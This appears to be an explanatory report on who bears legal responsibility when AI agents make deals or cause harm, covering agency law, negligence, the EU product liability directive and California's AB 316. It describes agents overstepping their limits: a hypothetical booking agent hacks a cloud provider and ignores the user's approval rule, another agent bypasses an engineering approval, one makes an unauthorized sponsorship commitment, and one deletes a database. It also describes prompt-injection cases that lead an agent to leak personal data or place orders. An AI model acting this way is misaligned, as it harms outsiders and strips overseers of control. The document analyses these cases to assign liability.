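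In one example, a coding agent adds a check on international bank account numbers to a payment program. One run writes the check directly and passes. A second uses a software library that the company hasn't approved, so the result fails. A third writes different code from the first but also passes, and the process treats the two as equivalent. But the conditions for passing don't specify whether lowercase letters are acceptable, so a program that accepts them and one that rejects them could both pass.

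An invoice agent can read invoices and look up data differently from run to run, while the payment program applies a fixed check. The record of a run would hold the starting data, the steps the agent took, the result of each check, the accepted payment, the model's settings and the rules in force. An auditor could then see, without running the model again, why the program allowed the payment.

Mandl and colleagues recommend a strict check before any action that is easy to check but hard to reverse, such as a payment against an order. When the result is hard both to check and to reverse, they recommend a person's approval or no model at all. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether it makes processes more stable or easier to trace. The check doesn't undo anything a tool has done before it, so the agent shouldn't file a note that an invoice is paid until the payment program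 has confirmed the payment.

### Privacy, storage and tampering

A complete record of a run contains suppliers' emails, bank details and sometimes passwords or tokens. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing agents against recorded runs, removes sensitive values before it writes anything to disk. That protects against a leak, but the company may need one of those values in a dispute over a diverted payment. It should delete passwords and tokens entirely, and keep account numbers in a separate store that few people can open. Replacing an account number with an ordinary hash gives little protection if the number is short, because someone can hash every possible number and compare the results.

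Storage is a smaller problem for this agent. If each run makes eight model calls and each saved context takes 50 kilobytes, 400 invoices a month produce 160 megabytes, or about 2 gigabytes a year. A coding agent that works for hours would need far more. In either case, the company has to decide how long to keep personal data. Keeping it longer helps with late disputes but increases the harm from a leak.

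The other side in a dispute can also ask whether someone edited the record. The company can make edits detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. It can also give the latest hash to an outside party each day, so that it can't rebuild the whole chain unnoticed. NovaFabric also signs its records and can add an independent timestamp. These measures can reveal later editing, but they don't show whether an entry was accurate when it was made.

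A recorder can also fail while the agent keeps working. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric so that, by default, an error in the recorder doesn't stop the agent. For payments, the company should instead block each payment until the payment program has saved its own entry.

### What a dispute will turn on

| Question | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|
| Who entered the account number that received the money, and when? | The history of the supplier's record, and the bank's payment record |
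| What text led to the payment, and who could have written it? | The saved context, the original email and the tool descriptions |
| Did the company permit the payment? | The rules and limits in force, and the payment program's decision |
| Did a person approve it, and what did they see? | The approval record and a copy of the approval screen |
| Which program used the credential? | The token issuer's log and the logs of each service |
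| Had the model or a server changed since the last test? | Version records, description hashes and test results |
| When did someone notice the error, and what did they do? | Alerts, emails and any request to the bank to recall the money |

Other firms hold some of the records needed to reconstruct a run. If a changed tool description led to a wrong payment, the company's saved copy shows what the model received, but only the server operator's records may show who changed the description. The operator may not have to disclose those records and may delete them after a few weeks. The company should therefore agree with the operator on access and a retention period before connecting the server, and ask it to preserve its logs as soon as anyone suspects an error.

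## Deciding who is bound by an agent's deals and statements

The company's records may show that its invoice agent wrote "We accept" to a supplier, but they don't settle whether the company has to honour the deal. Courts and legal writers largely agree that software is not a legal person, so it can't owe a debt or be a party to a contract, and a court has to attribute its acts to a person or company. Powell notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them.

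In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. According to the textbook author Kleinberger (2011), a program can't be an agent in this sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. Below, "legal agent" means such a person or company, and "agent" alone still means the software.

The invoice agent can't send email under the restricted permissions described earlier. Suppose the company later lets it agree on orders and prices with suppliers by email, up to $5,000.

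### What American statutes settle

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program used to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review, and the invoice agent fits that definition.

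Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can form one too. The company therefore can't escape a deal merely because no employee read the emails. According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which under the comments includes acts of the person's electronic agent. The drafters reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, since the tool has no will of its own. They gave the example of a car maker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. They also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

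The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can "probably" enter into binding transactions for their users. The caution is justified because UETA leaves contract terms and most questions of mistake to other law.

The federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, also prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. This applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and the provision contains no test for deciding when it is.

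UETA treats mistakes by people and by software differently. If a sole trader types $184 instead of $1,840 when dealing with a company's agent, the trader may be able to undo the deal if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The trader must also report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited. The company has no matching right when its own agent makes the error. Under the comments, that is a system error, generally governed by the law of mistake.

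### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

A legal agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose manager asks them to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for one courier when others charge $100 and $75. The manager never mentioned couriers, but the urgency probably gave the assistant implied authority to choose the expensive one.

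A court can't easily determine what software reasonably believed. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, suggests looking for express authority in the user's commands and settings. Implied authority might come from the user repeatedly letting the agent do a certain kind of task. If the company told its agent to agree reasonable prices with regular suppliers, and the agent accepts a price of $4,800 for goods that usually cost $4,000, the company has probably authorized the purchase, even though it's a bad bargain. If the company told the agent never to exceed last year's prices, it has not authorized the purchase. It has not authorized a $6,000 order either.

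The supplier may still enforce that $6,000 order through apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that the other party must reasonably believe the actor has authority, and that this belief must be traceable to something the principal (here, the company) said or did. If the company has honoured twenty emailed orders from the agent, several of them close to $5,000, a supplier could reasonably believe that the agent may also place an order for $6,000. The supplier would find it much harder to enforce a first order for $60,000.

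The company's internal limit doesn't change this if the supplier has never heard of it. According to Alexi's *Contract Formation the Principal and the Third Party*, a principal's secret instructions do not make the other party's expectation less reasonable. Ham's *Apparent Authority Agency Law* points out that the company can restrict apparent authority by telling suppliers about the limit, so it should notify them that any order above $5,000 needs confirmation from a named employee.

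A company that never presented the agent as authorized can still be liable through estoppel. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the company can be liable if it carelessly caused the supplier to believe the agent was authorized, or knew of that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The supplier must also have changed its position because of the belief, for example by buying materials for the order.

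Ratification is approval after the fact. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, explains in *Ratification* that it binds the principal as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a conscious decision to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. An automatic entry in the accounts probably wouldn't meet that standard. A manager who learns that the agent has agreed to a $6,000 order and then keeps the goods may well have ratified the order, so the company should reject an unwanted deal as soon as someone notices it.

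| Test | Agent accepts $4,800 for $4,000 goods | Agent accepts a $6,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority: did the company permit it? | Probably, if the agent could agree prices | No |
| Apparent authority: did the company's conduct lead the supplier to believe so? | Matters only if the instructions ruled out the price | Possibly, if the supplier didn't know the limit and the company had honoured similar orders |
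| Ratification: did the company knowingly approve it later? | Matters only if the instructions ruled out the price | Yes, if a manager knew the facts and approved the deal |

### A chatbot's wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly indicated that the customer could claim the discount after buying a ticket, and the airline later refused to pay it. Desai and Riedl recount the airline's defence that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. The British Columbia tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held the airline responsible for information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

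TinyFish's newsletter *The Load-Bearing Word* points out that the decision is narrow. The tribunal treated the dispute as a tort case about bad advice, so it did not decide whether software can form a contract. The case was also a small claim, and the ruling doesn't bind courts. The chatbot only answered a question. Still, the case suggests that the company will be held responsible for what its agent tells suppliers, such as a false promise that a payment is on its way.

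### A vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that software employers use to screen job applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. He sued the vendor, Workday, instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual function of rejecting and advancing candidates.

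Under this theory, the legal agent is Workday the company. Mondaq's article calls the tools themselves the employer's agent, which could make it seem that the court treated software as a legal agent.

In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age claims as a collective action that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). On 22 June 2026 it also let claims under California's employment law proceed. Under that law, Workday would be directly liable for its own regulated activities on its customers' behalf, whether or not the customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (2026). The June order decided only which claims could go forward, and no court had yet found that the software discriminated.

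The case is about the meaning of "agent" in discrimination law, so it doesn't decide who must honour a contract. It does show that a vendor can face claims of its own when customers hand it part of their decision-making. A vendor whose product chooses suppliers is much closer to that position than the operator of the notes server, which only stores text.

### A mistake between trading programs

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute over deals made by software. In April 2017, a fault cut off Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange from outside market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked enough market data. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

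Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. That defence normally requires the other side to have known of the mistake, but no person at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and up to the time of the trades. It found that the programmer had not set the price to exploit a mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognized a fundamental mistake.

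The majority reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, their programmers had in effect decided in advance how they would trade. Nobody decides in advance which price a language model will accept. If the invoice agent agrees to pay $4,840 for goods worth $484, a court could consider what the employee who wrote its instructions knew, but that employee may never have thought about those goods. Mance's test is easier to apply to such an agent because it depends on how the deal would look to a reasonable person.

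None of the three cases involved a language model making a contract:

| Case | What the software did | Who was or may be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Answered a question | The airline that put the chatbot on its website |
| *Mobley* | Screened job applicants | Possibly the vendor, as the employers' legal agent |
| *Quoine* | Traded under fixed rules | The firms that traded through the programs, with the programmer's knowledge deciding the issue of mistake |

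The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, covers contracts made by automated systems, including those that use AI. It attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

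### The dispute over agency law

Some scholars would go further and treat sophisticated software as a legal agent. Chopra and White argued in 2011 that the law would eventually have to give legal personality to agents as they became more independent. Desai and Riedl oppose this because companies could then use their software's legal status to limit their own liability. They see Air Canada's defence as a predictable step in that direction.

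Desai and Riedl also argue that the doctrines of agency law don't fit software. Legal agency begins with consent, which software can't give. The threat of lost pay, damages or a lawsuit keeps legal agents within their authority, but software doesn't respond to such threats. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law only as a list of problems to solve, such as unclear authority and conflicts of interest, and look to software engineering for solutions. A seller's API can require authentication, a user can ask to confirm each purchase, and a bank can send an alert about any payment above $250.

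These controls help a consumer paying by credit card more than a company whose invoice agent pays by bank transfer. The consumer can dispute a charge, but the company usually depends on the bank to recover the money.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) also studies AI agents through agency law. Desai and Riedl criticize Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and neglecting the outsiders who deal with an agent. But they acknowledge that Kolt, too, finds no simple equivalents for agency law's mechanisms when the agent is software.

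A sharper disagreement concerns loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to put the user's interests first and avoid conflicts of interest. In one of their examples, an agent buys a record player for $350 instead of an identical one for $300 because the seller of the $350 one pays the agent's provider a commission. The anonymous position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) argues that undivided loyalty is impossible because the model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all impose rules on the model, and the developer's safety rules have to override the user's instructions. It also argues that an agent obeying only its user would carry out illegal orders.

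Desai and Riedl recognize this tension and want to keep protections against harm to society, so their proposal stops short of complete obedience. A provider could ban secret commissions and still keep the rules against fraud. The paper's objection is stronger against the claim that an agent could ever owe its user a human agent's full duty of loyalty.

*Agents Aren't Agents* also observes that software has no assets to pay damages with. It concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would take full responsibility for the software's actions. That could fit the paper's main example, a literary agency that uses software to represent authors. It fits the invoice agent less well, because the company using that agent sets its task, credentials and limits. Providers can also narrow their responsibility in their terms of service.

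Much of this dispute matters little to a supplier who wants to enforce an order, because consent, loyalty and the ability to pay concern the relationship between a principal and its legal agent. Apparent authority depends on the company's conduct and the supplier's belief, and a court can examine both without treating the software as a person. The main difficulty for suppliers is that an agent's actions can differ from run to run. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that outsiders can't confidently infer an agent's authority when this happens. Even if past orders don't predict what the agent will do next, they are still evidence of what the company was willing to honour.

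### Orders that an outsider induced

Suppose an outsider sends the invoice agent an email with hidden instructions, and the agent orders $4,800 of equipment from an honest supplier. The supplier ships it to an address the outsider chose. The law is unsettled on whether the company has to pay.

The supplier can compare the agent to an employee deceived by a fraudster. An employee with authority to buy equipment keeps that authority when someone lies about why the company needs the equipment. The supplier received an ordinary order from the company's system and could not see the hidden text. The company chose the agent, connected it to a mailbox open to strangers and could have restricted it.

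The company can compare the order to a forgery, since an outsider chose its contents. It can also point to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, under which apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If the company gave the agent a mailbox only to read invoices and never honoured an order from the agent, the order doesn't show that the agent had authority to buy. If the company had honoured twenty earlier orders, the supplier's belief in that authority would come from the company's own conduct, regardless of the hidden text.

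UETA doesn't clearly settle whether a company is bound by an order its agent sends after a prompt injection. Under UETA's comments, evidence of forgery can rebut attribution, and a security procedure might help overcome a claim that a hacker intervened. But after a prompt injection, the credentials are genuine and nobody has broken into the account, so security records can prove that the company's agent sent the order but not that the company wanted it. TinyFish describes a memorandum to UETA's drafters that proposed defences for hijacking, malfunction and "unpredictable operation", but section 14 contains none of them.

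An honest supplier with a history of similar orders probably has the better argument. A supplier that ignored an unfamiliar delivery address would have a weaker case, and one that planted the text could not reasonably rely on the order.

Apparent authority does little to help the company when a fraudster impersonates a supplier. In the earlier example, the agent sent $4,800 to an account number from a false email. The real supplier did nothing to suggest that the fraudster acted for it, so the company probably still owes the supplier the money. The company might have an estoppel argument if the supplier knew that someone had taken over its mailbox and failed to warn its customers.

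The company can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with suppliers that they will call a known number before shipping any order above a certain amount or to a new address. UETA counts such a callback as a security procedure. In one of the drafters' examples, a buyer orders 100 items and its own computer system changes the number to 1,000. If the parties had agreed on a callback that would have revealed the change, and only the supplier failed to follow it, the buyer could avoid the effect of the altered order. It is less clear that this rule covers an order that an outsider induced from the start, so the agreement should specify that no order that requires a call binds the company until the call has taken place.

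## Deciding who pays when an agent harms an outsider

A supplier who wants to enforce an agent's order can argue that a contract exists, but a stranger harmed by the same agent usually can't rely on one, because in general only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The stranger has to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, and find a defendant among the model developer, the agent developer, the operator of each MCP server, the deployer and the user.

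In common law countries the main claim is negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. Two documents from 2026 apply these rules to AI, but neither binds a court. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the views of more than 20 lawyers and other experts, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement published in July by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it after a public consultation.

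### The agent that broke in to book a class

The Singapore group tested the law on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that operates a web browser. Y's terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible. Alice, a customer, keeps her phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent a link to it. In every task, she tells the agent to ask before it takes a high-impact action.

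Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. Z loses money through extra downtime. The break-in also exposes other customers' documents, and some of the people named in them have their identities stolen. In its written reasoning, the agent recognizes the step as high-impact but notes that Alice is asleep and the class might fill up.

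Z and the strangers want compensation. (Whether the break-in also violated computer-intrusion law is a separate question.)

### Duty of care

The group accepted that carelessness by any of the firms could foreseeably harm Z and the strangers. Proximity, the closeness between claimant and defendant that Singapore's courts also require, was harder to establish. Y had no dealings with the people whose files Z stored, and a duty to them would be close to a duty to everyone. Tool access adds to this difficulty because an agent that can use any website can harm almost anyone. Some members argued in favour of a duty, on the grounds that the firms with the most control over an agent should have its potential victims in mind.

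The UK drafters distinguish between specialized and general products. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, they think the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if the developer should have known that the tool makes errors radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it could not foresee. On this view, a firm that sells a product for paying invoices is more exposed to liability than the firm whose model it uses.

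The drafters also suggest that a developer who issues safety updates may be more likely to have taken on a duty. This could discourage updates, but A&O Shearman expects the incentive to issue them to be stronger, since leaving a known fault unfixed makes both harm and a finding of carelessness more likely.

English courts are reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, which is what a misdirected payment usually causes. Singapore's courts apply the same test to every kind of loss, so a claim there doesn't face that obstacle.

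A claimant also can't treat the agent as an employee. Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this rule needs a legal person who committed the wrong, and software isn't one, so the claimant must usually prove that the company itself was careless. An exception covers duties that a party can't delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. A hospital could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it chose and used the tool carefully.

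### Breach

To decide who was careless, the Singapore group asked what each party controlled.

| Party | What it could have done | What it could say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclose known weaknesses | It could not anticipate every use |
| Provider of the browser tool | Block sites known to be harmful | The tool worked as designed |
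| Company Y | Test the agent for unsafe actions and build in approval steps | It warned users |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask, and watch what it does | She did tell it, and constant monitoring would defeat the purpose |
| Cloud provider Z | Secure its servers | It met the industry standard |

With so many suppliers, each can argue that another should have provided the missing safeguard. The group thought model developers should handle general risks and deployers should handle the risks of their particular use. Some members wanted developers to do more because they control the model's basic behaviour.

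Non-determinism makes the standard unclear. No court has decided whether 300 clean test runs, which can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, are enough for an agent that pays bills. English courts are likely to consider industry guidance and the defendant's testing. The six cyber security agencies advise giving agents little access and requiring approval for high-impact actions. Their advice isn't law, but ignoring it could count against a company.

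Y's disclaimer may help Y against Alice, but Z and the strangers never agreed to it. The Singapore group also worried that if every firm can disclaim unpredictable behaviour, users will bear all the risk.

### Foreseeability

The law usually requires that a defendant could have foreseen a risk of harm and the type of harm, but not exactly how it would happen. One example in IMDA's paper is a trading agent that causes financial loss by stealing from other users' accounts. Its deployer might not have foreseen theft but could have foreseen financial loss from bad trades, so arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's actions may not be a defence.

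The argument is stronger for the booking agent. Identity theft from a cloud provider's files is far outside the usual risks of booking a class, and some members saw the break-in as an abnormal escalation. Others replied that everyone in the industry knows agents act unpredictably, so the firms had foreseen and accepted the risk. The outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss from an unauthorized action" was foreseeable, but "identity theft after a break-in at a cloud provider" may not have been.

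Each published incident makes it harder for developers to argue that they could not have foreseen an agent bypassing an instruction to ask first. One group member described an agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a software fix. The engineer was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step.

The UK drafters are more confident that a claimant could succeed. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes their view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A court would still have to decide whether they were foreseeable, the question that divided the Singapore group.

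### Causation and proof

A claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. An outsider starts without the logs, prompts or code, and several firms may hold parts of them as trade secrets. Some members of the Singapore group doubted that anyone could trace certain errors to a fault in a model's training data, because there is no agreed standard for how much data is enough.

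The booking agent's written reasoning is only weak evidence of why it acted, as is any explanation an agent gives later. So although the reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, since the agent ignored the one she gave, it doesn't settle the question.

A&O Shearman reports that the UK drafters suggest simulations with different inputs or safeguards. The rerun method in *Causal Agent Replay* could supply them. Suppose the agent repeats a harmful action in 40% of reruns, and a safeguard the company left out would have reduced that to 25%. If the safeguard never causes the harm itself, the chance that it would have prevented this particular loss is:

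```
(40 - 25) / 40 = 37.5%
```

That falls short of the usual civil standard, which requires a fact to be more likely than not. If the safeguard would have reduced the rate to 15%, the chance would be 62.5%, which meets the standard. A safeguard can therefore reduce harm substantially even when a claimant can't prove that its absence caused a particular loss. Courts may also hesitate to decide a case on statistics alone.

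English law can help a claimant who has gaps in the evidence. If the defendant failed to keep relevant records, the court can draw inferences in the claimant's favour. In *Fairchild* (2002), where science could not establish the cause of an injury, the claimant only had to show that the defendant had materially increased the risk. Courts have applied the *Fairchild* approach only to personal injury, so an outsider who lost money can't count on it.

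### When every firm was careful

Some losses may occur without anyone being careless. Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, would still give the victim someone to sue. The Singapore group considered making several specified firms liable from the start, with one paying the victim and then recovering shares from the others. The victim would avoid the dispute over who caused what, but the firms would still have to settle it among themselves.

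Some members objected that an agent's possible harms have no clear limit, unlike those of most products, so firms might refuse to offer agents. They also feared that careful and careless firms would pay alike. Others replied that a careful firm still chose to release something it knew to be unpredictable. The group discussed compromises, such as a cap on damages or strict liability only for high-risk uses, but recommended none.

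English law already imposes strict liability for some defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, whose author was in the statement's expert group, explains that the Act probably doesn't cover AI that is purely software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review that.

### What the EU's new directive covers

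The European Union has gone further with Directive 2024/2853, which treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for damage caused by a defect, as Solicitors Journal outlines. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country is late, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can.

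Several of its rules address the problems of proof described above:

- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or malfunctioned obviously in normal use.
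- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. But an agent developer that keeps no usable record of its product's runs will find that hard.

However, the directive allows only people to claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. Financial loss and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own. In the Singapore example, Z could not claim because it is a company, and the strangers could not claim for their stolen money. PocketOS, whose agent deleted its business database, could not claim either.

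Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt, an exemption that probably covers many hobbyists' MCP servers. A manufacturer that builds such a server into a commercial product is still liable if the server makes the product defective.

For other losses, claimants depend on national law. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't address private-law liability, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026). In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including by presuming causation in some cases, but it later withdrew the proposal.

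### American law and California's AB 316

The United States has no equivalent national law, and courts are still working out how product liability applies to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. The court relied on allegations about the product's design and the foreseeability of harm, and did not decide whether the defendants were liable. American courts are generally much less willing to allow recovery in tort between strangers for purely financial loss than for a death.

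Foreseeability is as disputed here as elsewhere. LawAI, a research institute, has published a proposal to keep foreseeability as a limit on negligence liability but adjust it to the risks of autonomous agents.

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it escapes liability because the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Mondaq article by the law firm Jones Walker stresses that the statute is narrow, since it does not create strict liability and still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

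If the invoice agent leaked a stranger's data, the statute would bar the company from defending itself by saying "the agent did it, not us". The company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the leak, that the server operator caused it, or that the stranger was partly at fault. The agent's autonomy can still matter to the first argument, because the company may cite the agent's unpredictability as evidence that the leak was unforeseeable. The claimant would still have to prove negligence.

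### Three proposals for assigning responsibility

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts look for the point where an agent departed from the task its user had authorized. In one of Yao's cases, first reported by the *New York Times*, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

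Yao would have a court check the log for four things: the user's goal, a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk and lacked confirmation. The sponsorship was an unauthorized means to an authorized goal. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client sets the goal and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would shift to the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without confirmation. If the agent pursued a new goal of its own, the user would not be liable for its acts, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

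The booking agent's break-in also served an authorized goal, so Y would probably have to explain why the only safeguard keeping the agent out of Z's servers was an instruction in the prompt, with no approval step in the software.

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers that requires confirmation before high-risk acts, visible uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goal, and logs that reveal tampering. A court could examine these more easily than a model's internal workings. But Yao acknowledges that users may confirm everything out of habit. The firm most likely to be sued also often controls the log, and Yao would count missing records against that firm. Another weakness is that vague instructions could reduce a user's liability under the contractor comparison, because the user controls less of the agent's method. Yao limits this by holding users partly responsible if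 they knowingly grant blanket authority.

Some legal claims require intent, which software may not have. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, so they can do the same with AI without making it a legal person. Their five factors are:

- how far the system went beyond what a person directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles
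- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- whether it worked in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

The booking agent scores highly on the first two factors. But Jones Walker points out that no court has adopted the factors as a test. They are also less useful in negligence cases, which don't require intent. Even if a court found that the agent's conduct counted as intentional, it would still have to decide which of Y, Alice and the model developer should pay.

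The third proposal comes from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, sorting them by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes four groups:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's business-advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
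| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that earns money and creates further agents by itself |

One of the framework's developers compares ownerless agents to wild animals: "If a wolf bites you, there's no one to sue" (Harvard Gazette, 2026). The team wants regulation to keep ownerless, high-risk agents away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. Insurance pools or public funds could compensate victims.

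The comparison with a dog fits an agent with one owner better than one with five suppliers. The danger a dog poses also changes little from day to day, while an administrator can make a harmless agent dangerous by connecting it to a bank account.

Weinstock also suggests treating truly untraceable agents somewhat like corporations. But for two thousand years, according to an article by Shruti Rajagopalan summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), non-human legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. An ownerless agent has no such officeholder, so legal personality would not by itself give its victim anyone to pursue.

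### One loss with three causes

Suppose the company never restricted its invoice agent, and its accounting token opens every document in the accounts. One document is a copy of an identity card belonging to a driver who works for a supplier. The driver has no contract with the company. The loss then happens in four steps:

1. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions.
2. The agent follows them and copies the driver's details into a note.
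3. The notes server doesn't check who is calling, so the fraudster connects and reads the note.
4. The fraudster uses the details to steal $9,000 from the driver.

The fraudster is liable but has disappeared. The driver can argue that either a narrower token or a server that checked its callers would have prevented the theft. Because each fault was necessary, the driver can meet the "but for" test against both the company and the server operator, and neither can avoid liability by blaming the other.

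The test works less well if the agent also emailed the details straight to the fraudster, because the theft would then have happened even with a secure server. Under English law, a "material contribution" to the damage can sometimes suffice instead, and the UK drafters see no reason in principle to exclude AI harms. Mills & Reeve describes this rule as covering harm that would have occurred in any event, but Mishcon de Reya limits it to contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient alone. On Mishcon de Reya's account, a leak that was enough by itself to cause the theft might not qualify.

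Prompt injection also combines two situations that the UK drafters treat differently. They think firms are likely to be liable when an AI acts autonomously, but unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses it. Here the agent chose the calls, but a fraudster wrote the instructions. The second conclusion has an exception for a defendant that could and should have prevented the misuse. That exception could apply to the company, which issued the token, and to the operator, which left out the check. The model's developer is less directly involved, though the driver could argue that the developer knew its model sometimes follows injected instructions.

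The driver's prospects vary by legal system:

| Legal system | What helps the driver | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | One test of duty covers financial loss | Proximity to a company the driver never dealt with |
| England | Courts can draw inferences from missing records | Reluctance to protect strangers from purely financial loss |
| EU product liability | No need to prove fault | Stolen money and lost privacy aren't covered |
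| California | AB 316 rules out blaming the agent's autonomy | Proof of negligence, and limits on claims for purely financial loss |

In the EU and the UK, data protection law may offer a better route, because it lets people claim compensation when a firm mishandles their personal data. The Singapore paper and the UK statement do not cover that law.

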